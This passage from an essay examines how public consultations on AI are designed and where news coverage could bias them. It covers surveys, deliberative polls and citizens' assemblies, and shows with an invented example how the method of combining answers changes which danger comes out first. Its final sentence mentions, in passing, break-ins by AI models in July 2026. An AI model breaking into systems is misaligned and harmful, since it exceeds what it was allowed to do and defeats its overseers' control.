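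*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the organisers first wrote 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each of 1,002 Americans then voted on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding any of their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfil.

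Software then sorted participants into two groups, placing people who voted similarly together. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did. If 85% of each group agreed, the score was 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, just below the cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in one group agreed but only 60% of the other did, the score was 0.6.

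This rule would filter out some effects of the news. If the two groups had been liberals and conservatives, and they had agreed with a statement about extinction at the rates in YouGov's September 2026 poll (61% and 44%), the statement would have scored only 0.27. But concern about a scandal that alarmed both groups equally would easily pass.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about as well on language and mathematics. It was experimental, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had taken a principle on respecting disability rights from this research.

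Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had read news about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about four in ten had not, so the filter could have excluded a large minority.

### Ranking replies that OpenAI chose

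OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged examples instead of reading the Model Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had picked the prompts and generated the replies. It then had a reasoning model rank the same replies by the Model Spec, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

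OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. It did not check the final proposals with participants. It also warned that the more fundamental a rule is, the less likely public input is to change it.

These results came out on August 27, 2025, a day after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, so coverage of the case can't have influenced the answers. Even so, a researcher who read participants' comments on one conversation inferred that they would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference that an automated analysis of the same data missed.

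Such rankings can't show what OpenAI should work on first. Participants judged each behaviour separately. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which participants assessed without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. A participant could be happy with every reply and still want the company to spend the next year preventing loss of control.

### A survey every two months

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys held every two months about how people use AI, whether they trust it and how it is changing their lives. More than 6,000 people in 70 countries had taken part in seven rounds by the time the project published *How the World Lives with AI*. The project told a reader of its blog that each round has about 1,000 participants. That averages about 14 per country, too few to show much about opinion in any one place.

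A regular schedule should make it easier to tell lasting priorities from reactions to the news, but the subject changes between rounds. The sixth round was about AI agents, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. The eighth, in 2026, was about sharing the wealth that AI creates. The organization's *Built on Shared Knowledge* connects that round with recent proposals for a public wealth fund from OpenAI and for an "AI dividend" from Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress. A topical subject makes the answers more useful to politicians, but it also means that current events have influenced the exercise before anyone answers a question.

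### Briefings, discussion groups and assemblies

In a deliberative poll, a sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced information, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Then they answer the questionnaire again. The aim is to find their considered judgement.

Stanford University held such a poll in November 2025 with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents online. Academics and non-profits checked the briefing for balance, and some of them also served on the expert panels. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists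 the findings but no product that Meta changed as a result. The forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them, which left participants little room to say that companies should work on a different danger. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll held a month earlier, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed regulation. The poll was based on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing, and it did not cover chatbots or other generative AI.

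A citizens' assembly gives fewer people more time and asks them to write proposals. For *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026), researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them by weighted lottery. Over two weekends in November 2025, the 40 heard from experts and politicians, agreed on five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The EPFL AI Center published the proposals in February 2026 as a basis for political debate, but reported no government decision on them.

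The 177 volunteers were only 2.5% of the people invited. They were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to place themselves on the far right of the political scale. The lottery corrected for age, sex, education and politics, but not for how closely people followed AI news.

Some exercises don't try to represent the public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports the recommendations of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, who spent a day discussing AI in Edinburgh in spring 2026. Project Save the World, a group concerned with global threats, published the conclusions of people who had studied AI risks together for five weeks. Their list begins with the energy and water that data centres use. This concern rarely comes first in national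 polls, and its place on the list may reflect who joined.

The table shows what each of the main exercises asked about and where media coverage could most easily have affected it.

| Exercise | Asked about | Likeliest source of media influence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk vote, June 2023; Collective Intelligence Project | Which dangers matter most | Fieldwork soon after the extinction statement |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023; Huang and colleagues | Model behaviour | Only people who had read or talked about AI could join |
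| Collective alignment, 2025; OpenAI | Model behaviour | Prompts chosen because they were contentious |
| Global Dialogues, 2025–26; Collective Intelligence Project | Use, trust and a changing subject | Subjects taken from current debates |
| US poll, October 2025; Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | Rules for decision-making algorithms | An existing law set the agenda |
| Industry forum, November 2025; Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | Acceptable uses of AI agents | Briefing and expert panels |
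| Swiss assembly, November 2025; EPFL AI Center | Worries and policy proposals | Nearly two weeks of news between the weekends |

### Whether discussion changes the order

A balanced briefing could tell people about AI dangers that the news ignores, and how common the publicised ones are. This might well change which danger they put first. But no exercise seems to have asked people to rank AI dangers before and after such a briefing and compared their rankings with those of people who weren't briefed.

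Participants in the Swiss assembly reported a more favourable view of AI by the end, and the change was statistically significant. The organisers do not describe a comparison group, so the cause is unclear. Discussion may have dispelled exaggerated fears, or spending four pleasant days at an AI research centre may have made people like AI more.

The assembly's priorities also differed from those in the earlier survey. None of the six possible problems listed in the survey was about emotional dependence on AI, yet one of the assembly's five issues included limiting dependency and encouraging people to meet in person. In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, but this did not become one of the five issues. In their general message, the participants did ask for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves.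 Discussion may have changed how participants ranked the dangers, but the 40 participants were not typical of the 734 respondents, and they were writing proposals rather than rating worries.

The Harvard audience raised its average estimate of extinction risk even after hearing counterarguments, while counterarguments in the first AI Impacts poll were associated with lower estimates. The effect of hearing both sides may therefore depend on how well each side argues. Kestin and Soares also found that people at Harvard whose estimates rose tended to become more confident.

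Stanford's October 2025 poll had comparison groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. These are important because news coverage during an exercise can also change people's priorities. Suppose an assembly had met in September 2026, and the share of members who put extinction first rose from 20% to 32%. If the share rose from 20% to 29% among similar people who stayed at home, the discussion explains only 3 of the 12 points. The comparison shows how much the discussion added, but both final figures still include the effect of that month's news.

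Researchers can detect only large effects with groups of this size. If about 40% of people choose an option, the margin of error on the difference between 202 participants and 273 other people is about 9 percentage points. For groups of 52 and 67 people, it is about 18 points.

### One hundred people, three different winners

The order of dangers also depends on how organisers combine the answers. In the Swiss survey, 63% were highly concerned about uncontrollable AI and nearly as many, 59%, about job losses. When the same respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI got 21.3% of the choices and preventing unemployment got 9.1%.

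In an invented example, one hundred people rate their worry about three dangers from 0 to 10. They fall into three groups, and everyone within a group gives the same ratings.

| Number of people | Extinction | Job loss | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 35 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 25 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

One newspaper counts how many people rate each danger highest. Another averages the ratings. A third uses MaxDiff, which asks people to pick the "most" and "least" from a list of dangers. With three dangers, each person answers only one question. Each danger's score is its share of "most" picks minus its share of "least" picks.

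| Method | Extinction | Job loss | Misinformation | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 40 | 25 | 35 | Public fears extinction most |
| Average worry | 5.2 | 6.15 | 7.25 | Public fears misinformation most |
| MaxDiff | −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | Public fears job loss most |

All three headlines describe the same opinions. More people put extinction first than any other risk, but the other 60 people worry about it least. Everyone gives misinformation at least a middling rating, and 35 people give it a 10. Only a quarter of them put job loss first, but nobody puts it last.

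Suppose that a week of stories about fake videos leads three people in the first group to rate misinformation 10 and extinction 9. Those three people move misinformation into the lead on first choices, 38 to 37. The winners by average worry and MaxDiff stay the same. With other numbers, a similarly small shift could change the winner by one of those methods instead.

The list of options can change the result too. If the organisers had split misinformation into "fake videos" and "false news articles", the 35 people who fear it most might have divided almost evenly between them, leaving each option with fewer first choices than job loss.

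The right method depends on the purpose. A developer looking for a problem that hardly anyone would dismiss has reason to use MaxDiff, while one that wants to know whether a large minority finds some danger intolerable should look at first choices. Either developer should choose the method before seeing the data, because otherwise it could pick whichever one produces the priority it already had.

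### Who sets the question, and who answers it

The organisers of an exercise decide most of what it can find. In the Swiss assembly, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the opening presentation and spoke again the next day. The final proposals include lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL listed among the possible recipients. Participants might have supported research anyway. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 on a scale up to 11, but it is hard for anyone to notice what a presentation left out.

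Participants can correct the organisers' framing when they can add their own options. In the 2023 risk vote, the top five statements came from participants, although the organisers had written two-thirds of the list. Participants can't do this in an exercise like OpenAI's, where the company chose every prompt.

Critics also often object to the small samples. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people, 6 for the 250 or so in each country at Stanford's industry forum, and 15 for an assembly of 40. Defenders of assemblies answer that the purpose is to produce proposals and the reasons for them, not to poll the public. That is fair, but it also means that reports shouldn't present an assembly's votes as the percentage of the public that holds a view.

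AI tools could help far more people take part in discussions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for developing them, but acknowledges that they have worked only in carefully designed settings and are not yet reliable everywhere. People who distrust AI may also refuse to join a discussion that an AI moderates, which would leave some of the most worried people out of a consultation about AI's dangers.

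The effects of a discussion may fade once participants go back to their usual news. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, and his colleagues hope that informed opinion will give companies lasting guidance. That looks doubtful if participants return to their earlier views within two months, as people did after Battiston and colleagues' statements about automation. One reply is that advice can be good even if the adviser later forgets the reasons, just as a verdict can be right even though jurors forget most of the evidence. But a developer that cites an assembly to defend an unpopular decision will be addressing millions of people who never heard the arguments.

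A more basic objection is that companies ask the public about small matters and decide the large ones themselves. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover how a company is governed, and that it could do harm by distracting from public input on governance. For example, the industry forum asked which tasks people would hand over to AI agents, but some participants may have wanted to ask whether companies should build more capable agents at all. A government-run exercise could include that question, though the government would have its own reasons to prefer some answers.

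### Protecting the results from the news cycle

Repeating the same questions is the most useful safeguard. If job loss comes first in six rounds over a year, a single week of headlines can't be the reason. The Global Dialogues already run on such a schedule and track trust in AI across rounds, so their organisers could easily ask people to rank the same list of AI dangers each time. With 1,000 people in each round, a change of more than about 4 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Repetition can't correct for coverage that is lopsided all year, which would produce a stable but lopsided ranking.

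Organisers can also ask an unprompted question before showing a list. This reveals dangers that they forgot to list, as they might have forgotten dependency on AI in the Swiss survey. But it doesn't reduce the influence of the news, since people asked to name a danger tend to name one they have just heard about. If a danger ranks much higher in the unprompted answers than in the answers to the list, recent coverage may be the reason.

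Bartels's warning about self-reported exposure applies to asking participants what they have read or watched. A better method is to send invitations in random order over two or three months, so that chance determines whether someone answers before or after a scandal. Researchers can then count the news stories themselves instead of relying on participants' memory. Collective Constitutional AI asked people whether they had read about AI, but only to decide who could take part.

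Outsiders can look for omissions if organisers publish the briefing and the experts' names. Stanford provides the briefing materials for its US poll, and the Swiss report lists the speakers and summarises their subjects. Publishing these details doesn't show whether the material changed anyone's priorities. To find out, organisers could commission two briefings, one from researchers who worry most about extinction and one from critics who worry most about immediate harms, and randomly assign each to half the discussion groups. If both halves rank the risks in the same order, the developer can be much more confident in that ranking.

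Finally, exercises could keep facts and values apart by giving participants the range of expert estimates and asking what they would give up to reduce each risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports such estimates from 272 experts, who rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks separately. Leaving the estimates to experts follows the division of labour proposed in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), where assemblies decide in advance which values matter and how much risk is acceptable, specialists diagnose technical incidents, and assemblies judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. If an assembly had set limits on emergency action before July 2026, officials could have used them as a standard for responding to the break-ins by AI models, without having to agree on one while the break-ins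 were in the headlines.
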